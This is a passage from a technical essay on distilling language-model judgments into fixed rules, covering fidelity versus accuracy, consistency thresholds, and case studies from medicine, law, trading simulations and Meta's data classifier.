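Examples can supply that kind of local information. In the founder-screening study, Mahesh and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 the profiles of 120 startup founders, half of them successful, and asked for 30 rules in a single call. A program ran each rule on all 4,500 founders in the dataset, of whom 9% had succeeded. It kept a rule if

- the founders it matched had succeeded more often than average,
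- the difference was unlikely to be chance (p below 0.05), and
- it matched between 1% and 50% of founders.

One surviving rule checks whether the founder has already sold a company or taken one public. Founders who matched it succeeded about three times as often as average. Logistic regression then weights the rules and combines them into one prediction.

The second call to the model included a report on what the first set of rules had missed. The program had grouped founders by the rules they matched and found that 68% were in groups where the rules didn't separate successes from failures. GPT-5.2 received examples from these groups and wrote 30 more rules to separate them. The new rules were narrower. The significant ones matched 5.8% of founders on average, compared with 18.2% in the first set.

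In the table, precision is the share of picked founders who succeeded, and recall is the share of successful founders who were picked. F0.5 combines the two and gives precision more weight.

| What makes the decision | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules after one call | 30.6% | 21.0% | 27.7% |
| Rules after two calls | 37.5% | 16.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, judging each founder | 30.0% | 16.3% | 25.7% |
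| o3, judging each founder | 43.2% | 7.4% | 21.5% |

Mahesh and colleagues conclude that their final rules outperform GPT-4o. The rules have higher precision, but their reported F0.5 is slightly lower. That F0.5 also doesn't match their precision of 37.5% and recall of 16.3%, which should give 29.8%. Averaging over several test splits might explain part of the gap.

The filter used the outcomes of all 4,500 founders, including those the study later used to score the rules, so the scores are probably too high. Four of the five strongest rules from the second call match fewer than 1% of founders, which is below the study's minimum. The strongest, about experience in cybersecurity, matches around 17 founders. It seems safest to say that the rules did roughly as well as GPT-4o.

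This study freezes hypotheses about startup success that GPT-5.2 proposed and that were selected using real outcomes. GPT-5.2 was not used to judge the founders one by one, so the study can't show whether the model is better at writing rules or at judging founders directly.

### Repairing a rule round by round

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, describe a more thorough use of error reports. Their system starts from two sources. One is a table of statistics on each feature, computed from the training patients. The other is the language model's own notes on what medicine would lead one to expect of each feature, with a suggested threshold. From these the model, usually DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, writes a Python function that labels a patient positive or negative. It then revises the function in rounds:

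1. The system runs the current version on the training patients and lists those it gets wrong.
2. It makes a separate list of patients whom the previous version got right and the current one gets wrong.
3. The model receives a sample from each list, along with all earlier versions and the reasons for them, and makes a small change to a threshold, a weight or a condition.
4. Automatic checks reject code with errors. Every valid version stays on file, even if it does worse than the one before.

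After the last round, the system picks the version that does best on a separate set of validation patients.

The second list is a simple idea that the refund shop could copy. Suppose an engineer excludes all electronics from the refund rule to stop five bad approvals, and this blocks 200 good ones. A separate list shows the engineer that the latest edit caused those 200 errors, which a single list would mix with the rule's older mistakes.

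In one run, the first version labeled almost everyone positive. It correctly identified about 95% of the positive patients but only 15% of the negative ones. Later edits corrected most of this imbalance, and the system chose the tenth version.

The method compared best with its competitors when it had very little training data. On a critical-care dataset with ten training patients, its rules were 64.1% accurate, against 58.2% for the best of ten competing methods. With 3,000 training patients, the rules reached 70.5%, while the best competitors reached about 76%. The figure of ten patients is a little misleading, though, because choosing between versions used another 1,000 labeled patients.

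Xu and colleagues mostly compare methods by F1, which is a poor guide here. Half of the test patients were positive, so a rule that labeled everyone positive would score 0.667. On a second dataset, about depression, the system's rules scored between 0.587 and 0.623, with accuracy of 53% to 58%, not much better than chance.

The kind of mistakes a rule makes depends partly on which model wrote it. On the depression data, rules by GPT-5.5 had the best F1 of seven model set-ups but the worst accuracy, because they labeled most patients positive.

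#### Updating the rule when its inputs change

The system also has an update step for when a feature disappears. Xu and colleagues tested it on doctors' switch from the SIRS criteria to the SOFA score for assessing sepsis. If a hospital stopped recording the SIRS variables, any rule based on them would lose its inputs.

The update deletes the statistics and medical notes for the dropped features and produces new ones only for the added features. The model then gets the old rule and a list of what changed, and rewrites the rule. The new rule goes through the usual rounds of revision on new patients.

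In a simulation with 40 new training patients, the updated rule had an F1 of 0.685, compared with 0.665 for a rule written from scratch. Accuracy was nearly the same (58.9% and 59.1%). The updated rule classified more patients as positive, so it caught more of the positive patients (89.1% against 81.2%) but correctly ruled out fewer of the negative ones (28.7% against 37.0%). Updating the old rule left a readable record of which lines had changed and why, which may be reason enough to update a rule instead of replacing it.

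The finished rules freeze general medical knowledge and patterns in labeled outcomes. The model never judges individual patients, so the rules are not based on such judgments.

### Translating a written policy

Written policies contain exceptions so rare that a few hundred examples might not include one. Policies often express these exceptions as nested "unless" clauses. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) argue that such clauses are hard for language models to apply. All three work with Aethis, which develops the rule system in the study and is piloting it in British immigration cases, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have published their test scenarios and result files.

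One of their tests uses an invented law on spacecraft crews. To count as ready for flight, a pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence, unless the pilot is 60 or older, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt, whatever their age and the mission. As logic, a pilot meets the requirement if

> (500 hours and a licence) or (60 or older and not orbital) or (1,000 hours)

A 25-year-old with 1,500 hours and no licence qualifies through the last part alone. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got this case right in one of three runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Simpson and colleagues think models tend to treat the exemption for veterans as if it depended on age.

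The Aethis system freezes a language model's reading of the law into rules. The model writes each rule in a restricted language and cites the clause behind it. The system then compiles the rules into formulas for a constraint solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once. Given an applicant's details, the solver returns yes or no in under a millisecond.

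Of the main benchmark's 225 scenarios, 99 concern two real requirements for British citizenship, 68 concern the spacecraft law, and 58 concern an invented insurance policy for construction projects. The solver gave the expected answer in all 225. The stronger language models also made no mistakes on the citizenship scenarios, where the exceptions are less deeply nested. On the spacecraft law, GPT-5.4 got all 68 right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 61.

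When the researchers ran Opus ten more times on each of its seven failures, it was wrong all 70 times, so a majority vote over repeated runs would not have helped. A prompt that warned about exceptions cut wrong refusals from seven to four but introduced 20 wrong approvals.

### Errors in the specification and errors in execution

The perfect score means little because, on this benchmark, the solver ran reference rules that no language model had written, and those same rules defined the expected answers. If a rule misstated the law, the expected answers would contain the same error.

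Suppose the refund shop's policy allows 30 days from delivery, but its rule counts from purchase. If the shop tests the rule against an answer key produced by that same rule, the rule will score 100%. It will still turn away a customer whose parcel took a week to arrive and who asked for a refund 25 days after delivery.

This is a *specification error*, in which the rule misstates the policy. In an *execution error*, the policy is stated correctly but whoever decides the case misapplies it, as Opus did with the veteran pilots. Running a rule as code prevents nearly all execution errors but not specification errors.

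Simpson and colleagues make the same distinction and guarantee only the execution. They say the specification can be wrong either because the system missed a relevant passage or because the model mistranslated one it found. Their main safeguard is a set of test cases, with expected answers written by experts, that a new rule must pass before it goes live. They acknowledge that no independent expert has compared the generated rules with the law, and that a wrong rule could pass the tests by coincidence.

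A later extension of the benchmark was somewhat less circular. The researchers wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios and explained each expected answer in prose before running the solver, so a faulty rule could at least have produced an answer that conflicted with the explanation.

| What makes the decision | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Aethis rules | 20 |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort | 20 |
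| GPT-5.4, default setting | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 |

These scores are too close to rank the systems. With only 20 scenarios, a system with a true accuracy of 84% could still get a perfect score.

Three of the four mistakes came from one scenario. On a £200 million project, builders damage sound property to reach a defective part. The policy covers such damage on projects of £100 million or more but, as the researchers read it, only if the claim first passes an earlier clause. This claim doesn't pass that clause, yet three of the four model set-ups said the policy covered the damage.

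Simpson and colleagues count this as a failure of the models, and the commentary supplied with the policy does describe this gap in cover. But a non-lawyer wrote the insurance scenarios, and no insurance professional has checked the answers. When three capable readers of a text disagree with a rule, it makes sense to check the rule before concluding that the readers are wrong.

### A new score under an old name

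The researchers ran the insurance scenarios in March 2026 and again in April with the same prompt. GPT-5.4 went from 56 of 58 correct (96.6%) to 100%, including on 16 scenarios added since March. Its name had not changed, and OpenAI had not announced a new version. On the spacecraft law, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 61 to 67 of 68 correct, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60.

Two extra correct answers are weak evidence that GPT-5.4 had changed, because a model's answers can vary between runs. The result for Opus is harder to attribute to chance, since it failed seven scenarios on every run in March but only one scenario in total in April. Either the model or something in the test set-up had changed. A change in the set-up is plausible because the researchers had earlier scored GPT-5.3 at 27% instead of 64% when their software cut off its answers. They also withdrew a finding about GPT-5.4's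 reasoning effort when they couldn't reproduce it.

This kind of drift in the teacher doesn't affect frozen rules, but most of the changes here were improvements, which frozen rules also miss. By April, GPT-5.4 and the two Opus models matched the Aethis rules on every insurance scenario in the original set, so the remaining reasons to use rules on those scenarios were repeatability, speed and cost rather than accuracy.

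### When a model still has to read the case

All 225 scenarios came with the facts already in structured fields. Simpson and colleagues also tried their system on nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal problems in which the facts are in prose. For these tasks, a language model did write the rules, from the published description of each task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read each case and filled in the fields, and the solver applied the rule. This isn't a frozen rule in the full sense, because only the solver's step is fixed and every case still needs a model to fill in the fields.

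| What makes the decision | Correct out of 949 |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 reads, rules decide | 900 (94.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 879 (92.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 871 (91.8%) |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 595 (62.7%) |

GPT-5.4's low score comes largely from the format of the prompt. On one task about contract clauses, it answered "yes" to 304 of 308 cases. Removing the worked examples from the prompt raised its score from 83 to 143 on the 154 cases used for the comparison, while the rules scored 150.

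The system's lead over the Claude models is statistically significant across all nine tasks, but the researchers chose three of them because they suited the system. On the other six, which they drew at random, the lead over either Claude model could be due to chance. The system also had advantages that the models working alone lacked. Its developers had seen the test cases for the three hand-picked tasks while tuning the rules, and they added guidance based on expert sources for some tasks.

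The rules helped most where the law combines several conditions. Under the American hearsay rule, for example, a statement is hearsay if someone made it outside court and a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true. Sonnet alone was right on 76.6% of the hearsay cases, and on 90.4% when it only established the facts and the solver combined them. For Opus, the stronger model, the gain was smaller, from 83.0% to 86.2%.

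The six random tasks mostly depend on a single question, such as whether a clause sets the damages for a breach in advance. A rule then has nothing to combine, so accuracy depends on how well the model reads the text. The system made 46 of its 49 errors on these tasks. The refund shop would face the same limit with the reasons its customers type in.

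## How closely a rule matches the model it came from

A team that freezes a model's judgments into a rule needs to compare the rule's answers with both the model's answers and the correct ones, because a rule can match one set closely and the other poorly.

### Fidelity, accuracy and the bound between them

For a case *x*, let *t(x)* be the teacher's answer, *r(x)* the rule's answer and *y(x)* the correct one. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defines the two measures as

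> fidelity of r = 1 − P( r(x) ≠ t(x) )
>
> accuracy of r = 1 − P( r(x) ≠ y(x) )

where P is the share of test cases. Replacing *r* with *t* in the second line gives the teacher's accuracy.

Where the rule and the teacher give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong. Only their disagreements can make one more accurate than the other. Let *a* be the share of cases where the rule is right and the teacher wrong, and *b* the share where the teacher is right and the rule wrong. Let *c* be the share where they give different wrong answers, which can only happen with three or more possible answers. Then

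> accuracy of r − accuracy of t = a − b
>
> 1 − fidelity = a + b + c

None of the three shares can be negative, so the first quantity can't be larger than the second in either direction:

> | accuracy of r − accuracy of t | ≤ 1 − fidelity

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves the same inequality by treating the rate of disagreement as a distance. The rule's error rate is at most its rate of disagreement with the teacher plus the teacher's error rate.

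If the teacher is 92% accurate, a rule with 99% fidelity must therefore be between 91% and 93% accurate. With lower fidelity the range is wide, and where the rule falls in it depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) compares a classifier that applies a written rulebook with two models trained to improve on it. On one dataset, the two models departed from the classifier about equally often, but only the second was clearly more accurate. The first corrected the classifier on 6.8% of inputs and introduced errors on 6.7%, so its accuracy was almost the same. The second corrected 8.7% and introduced errors on 4.2%, a gain of 4.5 percentage points.

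### Faithful and wrong, or less faithful and right

Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 of the small requests that the refund rule covers. Of these, 80 are for downloaded software, which the shop's policy excludes, but the teacher approved them all. The teacher rejected ten other requests, correctly, and made no other mistakes, so its accuracy is 92%. Here are two possible rules:

| Rule | Fidelity | Accuracy |
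|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 99% | 91% |
| Reject downloaded software, approve the rest | 91% | 99% |

The first rule disagrees with the teacher only on the ten rejections, and it copies all 80 of the teacher's mistakes. The second disagrees on 90 requests and is right on 80 of them.

Zhou calls this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Where the teacher is wrong, a rule cannot be both faithful to it and accurate. Zhou recommends choosing one measure according to the rule's purpose: accuracy if the rule will replace the teacher, fidelity if it will explain a teacher that stays in use. In the second case, a rule that outperforms the teacher is a poor explanation because it hides the teacher's mistakes. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, agrees and sees no coherent middle position.

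Fidelity is still useful to the shop, even though this argument is a reason to ignore it when a frozen rule replaces the teacher. Measuring fidelity takes only the teacher's answers, which the shop has by the thousand, while measuring accuracy takes reference labels. The shop can use the teacher's answers and the bound to calculate the most accuracy it could lose by switching to the rule. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, propose this use for any replacement of one model by another. They compressed two older language models to 4 bits per weight and, using only unlabeled product reviews, bounded the change in accuracy at about two percentage points.

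It also follows from the algebra that the clerk can find out which of two deciders is more accurate by judging only the cases on which they disagree. That is 10 requests for the first rule above and 90 for the second, instead of 1,000. This gives the difference in accuracy but not the accuracy itself, because the clerk never reviews the mistakes that the rule shares with the teacher.

High fidelity is least reassuring when the teacher is only slightly better than a simpler model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that simple copies of neural networks could match the networks closely and still miss their gains over simpler models. In several cases, the copy did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. For example, if the teacher is 93% accurate and a rule learned directly from reference labels is 91% accurate, a copy with 95% fidelity to the teacher might be only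 88% accurate.

Imperfect copying can also help. The J-Miner scorecards repeated only 66.2% of their teacher model's errors. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) reports a robot-navigation test in which a frozen decision tree handled 18.3 of 20 layouts correctly on average, against 16.3 for its teacher, a language model.

### What a single fidelity figure hides

An engineer could honestly report 99%, 89.8% or 99.4% as the "fidelity" in the refund example, depending on what is measured. The refund rule matches the teacher on 99% of the 6,000 requests it covers. If the shop instead let the whole extracted tree decide all 10,000 requests, the tree would reject the 2,000 larger requests that arrive within 30 days. The teacher approves 43% of those, so the two would agree on 57%. If they agreed on 95% of the 2,000 late requests, the tree's fidelity over all requests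 would be 89.8%. If the shop uses the rule and keeps the teacher as the fallback, the system matches the teacher on 99.4% of requests, because the teacher itself answers the other 4,000.

A fidelity figure should appear with its coverage. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, show that reducing coverage makes it easier for a simple copy to match the model. A team that misses its fidelity target can often reach it by dropping the hard cases, which is reasonable if the team also reports the drop in coverage.

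A rule's fidelity also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a rule matches the teacher on 99.5% of clothing requests and 90% of electronics requests. If 5% of requests are for electronics and the rest are for clothing, its fidelity is 99.0%. If electronics requests rise to 40% one week, its fidelity falls to 95.7%, even though neither the rule nor the teacher has changed.

The problem is worse when a rule's decisions affect which cases it handles next. Bewley distinguishes a copy's fidelity in situations the teacher encounters from its fidelity in situations the copy itself encounters. A copy that steers a car slightly differently from its teacher ends up in positions the teacher never reached, and a test on the teacher's driving is a poor measure of its fidelity there. In an earlier experiment that Bewley describes, the largest decision trees matched a driving policy on more than 99.9% of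 test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

#### Rare answers

The refund rule approves every request it covers. Suppose the 60 requests a day that the teacher would reject are all suspected fraud. The rule is then 99% faithful and misses every fraud case. A stricter rule might reject a customer's fourth refund request in a month. With invented numbers, the two rules compare with the teacher like this:

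| Teacher's answer | Refund rule approves | Refund rule rejects | Stricter rule approves | Stricter rule rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve (5,940) | 5,940 | 0 | 5,850 | 90 |
| Reject (60) | 60 | 0 | 15 | 45 |

*Recall* for an answer is the share of cases with that answer from the teacher on which the rule gives it too. The stricter rule's recall for rejections is 45 out of 60, or 75%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the recalls, so rare and common answers count equally. (In this comparison the teacher's answers stand in for the correct ones, despite the name.)

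| Measure | Refund rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 99% | 98.25% |
| Recall for approvals | 100% | 98.5% |
| Recall for rejections | 0% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 86.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.45 |

The last row is another common correction. *Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance from two unconnected deciders with the same approval rates:

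> kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The refund rule's 99% agreement with the teacher is no higher than expected by chance, so its kappa is zero. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) accepts a simple rule as a faithful copy of a model only if kappa is at least 0.8 and the rule passes other tests. The stricter rule would also fail the kappa test, mainly because it rejects 90 requests that the teacher approves.

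The shop could send the stricter rule's 135 rejections to the teacher instead. Coverage would fall from 60% of all requests to 58.65%, and fidelity on the covered requests would rise to 99.7%. Fifteen of the 60 suspected frauds would still get through, but the fidelity figure would not show this.

### When the teacher disagrees with itself

The definition of fidelity assumes that the teacher has one answer for each case, but a language model may answer differently each time it runs. Suppose it approves a certain request 90% of the time. Two independent runs both approve with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both reject with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree 82% of the time. A rule that always approves agrees with a run 90% of the time, which is more often than two runs agree with each other.

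The same holds for any request on which the teacher usually but not always gives the same answer. If every request were like this one, no fixed rule could exceed 90% fidelity, and a shop that required 95% would reject even the best possible rule.

Fixing the answer can also raise accuracy. If approval is correct, the rule is right every time and the teacher only 90% of the time, though the rule is wrong every time if approval is wrong. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) suggests that fixing the answer is one reason simple models outperformed the neural network they learned from. The network sampled its actions from its probabilities and sometimes picked a poor one, while the simple models always chose the same action in the same situation.

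#### Measuring the teacher against itself

*Staged Semantic Distillation* (Niu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure that takes this randomness into account. The teacher is a language model that plays 200 traders in a simulated stock market. Each trader writes an analysis of the day and then buys or sells. The student, a small neural network, learned to make the same decisions from one recorded run of the simulation.

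That recording contains only one draw of each decision, and a fresh draw might have been different. Niu and colleagues therefore ran the teacher again 20 times on each of 1,998 test decisions and calculated how often a fresh answer matched the recorded one. This is the teacher's *re-sampling level*. Their main ratio is

> R = student's agreement with the recorded decisions / teacher's re-sampling level

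with both parts measured as balanced accuracy. They calculated it under two conditions. In one, the teacher and the student received the analysis from the recording and only had to decide. In the other, each had to produce a new analysis first, which the student did as a list of numbers instead of text. The second comparison uses 1,982 of the decisions.

| Measure | Recorded analysis | New analysis |
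|---|---|---|
| Teacher's re-sampling level | 93.7% | 78.6% |
| Student's agreement | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| R for the student | 97.1% | 92.3% |
| R for a constant answer | 53.4% | 63.6% |

Most of the teacher's randomness evidently came from writing the analysis. The student's 72.5% is not far below the teacher's own 78.6%.

But R overstates how closely the student matches the teacher. A program that always answers "buy" has a balanced accuracy of 50%, and dividing that by the teacher's 78.6% gives an R of 63.6%. With a less accurate teacher, the same program would have an even higher R. The student's gain over the 50% chance level was about 94% of the teacher's in the first condition and 79% in the second.

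R can also exceed 100%, for the reason given above. If the teacher gave its usual answer 90% of the time on every case, and the two answers were equally common, a rule that always gave the usual answer would have an R of 0.90 / 0.82, or 110%. Niu and colleagues estimate that always giving the teacher's most common answer would match 94.8% of the recorded decisions in the first condition and 83.0% in the second. The student reached 96.0% and 87.4% of those levels. They seem a fairer standard for a frozen rule, which can give only one answer per case.

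The teacher was a hosted model whose provider doesn't let customers lock the version. The model could have changed in the four days between the recording and the replays, which would have distorted the comparison. Niu and colleagues repeated 128 of the replays another four days later, and the re-sampling level moved by less than half a point, which is within the noise.

The measure works for any kind of student, including a written rule, because it uses only the student's answers. The scores do not carry over to a written rule, because this student has 13.2 million parameters and takes in numerical summaries of the traders' news and analysis, which a short list of conditions could not do.

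A refund shop could find its teacher's re-sampling level by running the teacher once more on 1,000 recorded requests and counting how many answers stay the same. If 97% do, a rule with 97% fidelity matches the teacher about as closely as the teacher matches itself. The shop would need more replays, such as 20, only to learn which individual requests the teacher answers inconsistently.

### What a finite test can show

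Suppose the shop tests a new rule on 300 requests and finds no disagreement with the teacher. The true rate of disagreement could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no disagreement in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, that chance is 4.9%. A true rate of more than about 1% would therefore produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time, and the shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. The exact limit is

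> p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/*n* for large *n*. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a disagreement. Three disagreements in 300 would give a limit of about 2.6%, although the observed rate is 1%.

At 6,000 requests a day, a 1% disagreement rate means 60 disagreements a day. So a rule that agrees with the teacher on all 300 cases could still disagree with it as often as the original refund rule does.

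Bazinet and colleagues combine this kind of limit with the bound on accuracy to show that, with the chosen confidence, the rule's error rate is at most the teacher's error rate plus the upper limit on disagreement. This holds only if the test cases are a random sample of the cases that the rule will decide. For example, a test on October's requests can't support a claim about December's if the products and customers have changed.

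The test cases also must not be used to choose the rule. If the shop tries 20 candidate rules on the same 300 requests and keeps one that never disagreed with the model, it is more likely to have found a match by luck than if it had tried only one. A simple correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises the limit from about 1% to about 2%.

Checking a rule on rare answers takes a much larger sample. If the teacher rejects 1% of requests, a random 300 will contain about three rejections. Even if the rule matches all three, the 95% upper limit on the share of rejections it misses is 63%. To lower that limit to 1%, the shop needs about 300 rejections. At 60 rejections a day, it can collect them in five days, but only while the teacher is still judging requests.

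### The same decisions for different reasons

Suppose the shop sells gift cards only in the amount of $25, and nothing else costs exactly $25. The teacher rejects refunds on gift cards because they are gift cards. An extraction algorithm, which sees only a table of past decisions, could just as well produce this rule:

> If the amount is exactly $25, reject.

The rule and the teacher agree on every gift card request, and no test on past requests can tell them apart. Then the shop introduces a $30 gift card and a $25 scarf. The rule approves refunds on the new card and rejects them on the scarf, while the teacher does the opposite.

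A rule can match a model on every case and still rely on different features. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this using two features that always have the same value, where the model relies on one and the copy on the other. They also built a realistic example from the records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. Their classifier used race and gender to predict who would flee or commit another crime. A rule set that left out both, and used past jail terms and missed court dates instead, matched the classifier on 98.2% of held-out cases. Of the law students who saw the classifier itself, 9.1% said they would trust it enough to use it, compared with 88% of those who saw only the rule set, which they took to be an explanation of the classifier. The groups had only about ten people each, but the difference is very large.

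Some researchers call agreement on decisions *external fidelity* and agreement on the importance of each feature *internal fidelity* (e.g. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, 2024). Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski measured both on 30 datasets in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024). Rules trained on a model's decisions agreed with it well on test cases, with an average kappa of 0.82 or 0.83. But the features in the rules overlapped little with the model's most important ones, averaging between 0.18 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 (no features in common) to 1 (identical sets). The overlap may be low partly because the method compared a rule written for one case with a feature ranking for the whole dataset. When the researchers made the algorithm try the model's important features first, the overlap rose to around 0.7, but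 agreement on decisions usually fell somewhat.

When a shop replaces its teacher with a rule, the rule's conditions need to count as reasons under the shop's own refund policy, even if they differ from the teacher's reasons. If the teacher had been rejecting gift cards because of their price, a rule based on product type would be an improvement. A manager can check the conditions by reading the rule. A $25 price condition would fail that check because there is no such amount in the refund policy.

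Where the policy is less clear, an engineer can change one fact at a time. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* includes a similar test, in which researchers disable the parts of the model that a rule doesn't mention and check that the rule still matches the model. The shop can't disable parts of a hosted model, but it can edit the requests. An engineer could take a real gift card request, change the amount to $30 and give it to both the teacher and the rule. The teacher would still reject it and the rule would approve it, so the engineer would find the mismatch before any customer bought a $30 card.

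## Deciding which judgments are stable enough to freeze

The simplest way to choose which judgments to freeze is to turn a verdict into a rule once the model has given it ten times on the same kind of case. *The Rule Layer Ate My LLM*, a post published under the name of Kuro, an AI agent, recommends this threshold based on a small system called mushi. When an event might need Kuro's attention, mushi decides whether to skip it or wake Kuro, which uses about 50,000 tokens.

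At first, five handwritten rules decided 22% of events and a small language model decided the rest. The model's answers were often predictable. For example, it kept skipping routine status checks that came a few minutes after the last one and showed no changes, so skipping them became a rule. After 17 days of such additions, the rules had decided every event for 22 hours in a row.

Kuro reports no accuracy figures for the decisions, and once the rules cover every event, the model produces no verdicts to compare with theirs. Kuro predicts that the model will be used again when a new kind of event appears, but that will happen only if no existing rule matches the event.

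### What ten agreements show

If a model gives the same verdict on all ten tested cases that fit a pattern, that supports a *consistency* of only about 74% at 95% confidence, where consistency is the share of all cases fitting the pattern on which the model gives its usual verdict. This lower limit is 0.05^(1/10), from the formula for a test with no disagreements.

| Identical verdicts, with no exceptions | Consistency they support |
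|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

If the model skips a certain kind of event only 80% of the time, it still has an 11% chance of skipping the first ten, so a log with 50 such patterns would produce about five unreliable rules. The threshold is even weaker if any ten skips in a row count. At 90% consistency, the first such run appears after only about 19 cases on average.

Kuro's most productive rule, which covered status checks, rested on hundreds of verdicts, which is much better than a few. But if the events were nearly identical, those verdicts mostly show that the model gives the same answer when it sees the same event again. They are poor evidence about an unusual event that the rule also matches.

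The number of agreements needed depends on how much harm a mistake would do. One of mushi's original rules always wakes the agent for a message from a human, which wastes 50,000 tokens when the rule is wrong. A rule that wrongly skips an event could make the agent miss something important, possibly without anyone noticing. Ten agreements could therefore be plenty for a rule that wakes the agent but far too few for a rule that skips events.

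### Consistent and wrong

A model can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 repeated seven mistakes on every rerun by Simpson and colleagues, and all seven would have met Kuro's threshold for becoming rules.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these *self-consistent errors*. In its test, a model answers the same question 15 more times with some randomness, and an error counts as self-consistent if all 15 answers mean the same as the original wrong one. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that a detector that measures variation between answers scored 0.46 on such errors, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.88 on other errors.

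Althoubi also tested whether reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, using two Qwen3 models that can run with or without a written chain of reasoning on the same weights. Each model answered questions from five benchmarks, eight times with reasoning and eight times without. Althoubi then calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on for both models on all five benchmarks, typically by about 13 percentage points.

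Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions they got right in fewer than half their attempts fell from 37% to 14%. So a reasoning model is probably the better teacher, but asking it the same question again is a worse way to find its remaining mistakes.

How often a model is wrong when its answers agree depends on the difficulty of the task. Althoubi cites an experiment with graduate-level science questions in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is rough, because students ran the tests and nobody logged the model versions. Refund requests are much easier, so a shop's error rate should be far lower.

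Choosing the most consistent model as the teacher is no safer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared models on medical concepts and found that more self-consistent models were more prone to known medical mistakes than others with the same level of benchmark knowledge. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the model was vulnerable. Counting identical verdicts is therefore a reasonable way to find candidates for freezing, but checking whether those verdicts are right requires another source of answers.

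### From candidate to live rule at Meta

Meta's data classifier uses thresholds barely stricter than Kuro's, but only to pick candidate patterns. Meta then tests these candidates against human-reviewed labels and live traffic.

The classifier needs good evidence to produce good rules. It collects facts about each *asset*, such as a field or table, from the code that uses it, the team that owns it and the systems its data passes through. It then condenses these facts into an *evidence brief* for the language model. In Meta's example, the brief for an email field lists two signals that the field holds user data: an annotation for email-like content (weight 0.9) and a link to a user-facing logging system (weight 0.8). A contrary signal, that an infrastructure team owns the field, has a weight of 0.3.

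Meta's engineers found that hours of work on prompts made little difference when the evidence was poor. The classifier kept mistaking the "age" of a cache entry for a person's age until they gave it the code behind the field and the path its data took. Adding such evidence also helps with freezing, because a rule can check whether a field is "owned by this team and annotated as email" but not whether it "looks like personal data".

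To find new rules, the system searches past classifications in up to three stages:

1. It looks for patterns in a single field, such as a keyword or a range of numbers. At least two assets must fit the pattern, and at least 80% of them must have the same label, a share that Meta calls *purity*.
2. For categories still without a rule, it looks for combinations of conditions, with at least ten examples and 95% purity. The pattern must also hold up when the search uses only half the data.
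3. If engineers switch on an optional last stage, a language model proposes more complex conditions.

At the second stage's minimum of ten examples, all ten must agree to reach 95% purity, because nine out of ten is only 90%. Kuro's threshold requires the same number of agreements. The first stage's minimum is much weaker, because two agreements out of two support a true purity of only 22%.

A candidate rule must reach a higher precision on reviewed labels that the search did not use. If it fails, the system blocks it for a limited time so that the search doesn't immediately propose the same pattern again. If it passes, it runs in shadow mode and must pass further checks of quality, coverage and regressions before it is promoted. A person must also approve the promotion if it could change how sensitive data is protected.

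Meta used shadow mode to catch the broad rule that raised coverage but lowered recall for a sensitive class. The refund shop could make the same mistake by raising its limit from $40 to $60. Coverage would rise, and overall fidelity might too if most of the added requests were routine, but the new range could also contain most of the fraud. A team that tracked only coverage and average fidelity would promote the rule.

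Engineers never edit a released version of the rule set. They activate a new release by switching a pointer from the old version to the new one. The rules can run as Python, SQL or other code.

#### Hiding the answer from the rule

Some fields that describe an asset, such as an old privacy label, may already contain the answer, and the model could copy it. Meta therefore hides these fields from the model and excludes them from the automatic search for rules.

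The refund shop would need the same precaution. Suppose each order record has a "refund status" field that changes to "approved" after the model approves a request. An extraction algorithm would soon produce the rule "approve if the refund status is approved". This rule would match the teacher on every past request but be useless on new ones, where the field is still empty. Other circular fields are harder to spot, such as a code for the warehouse that handles only approved returns.

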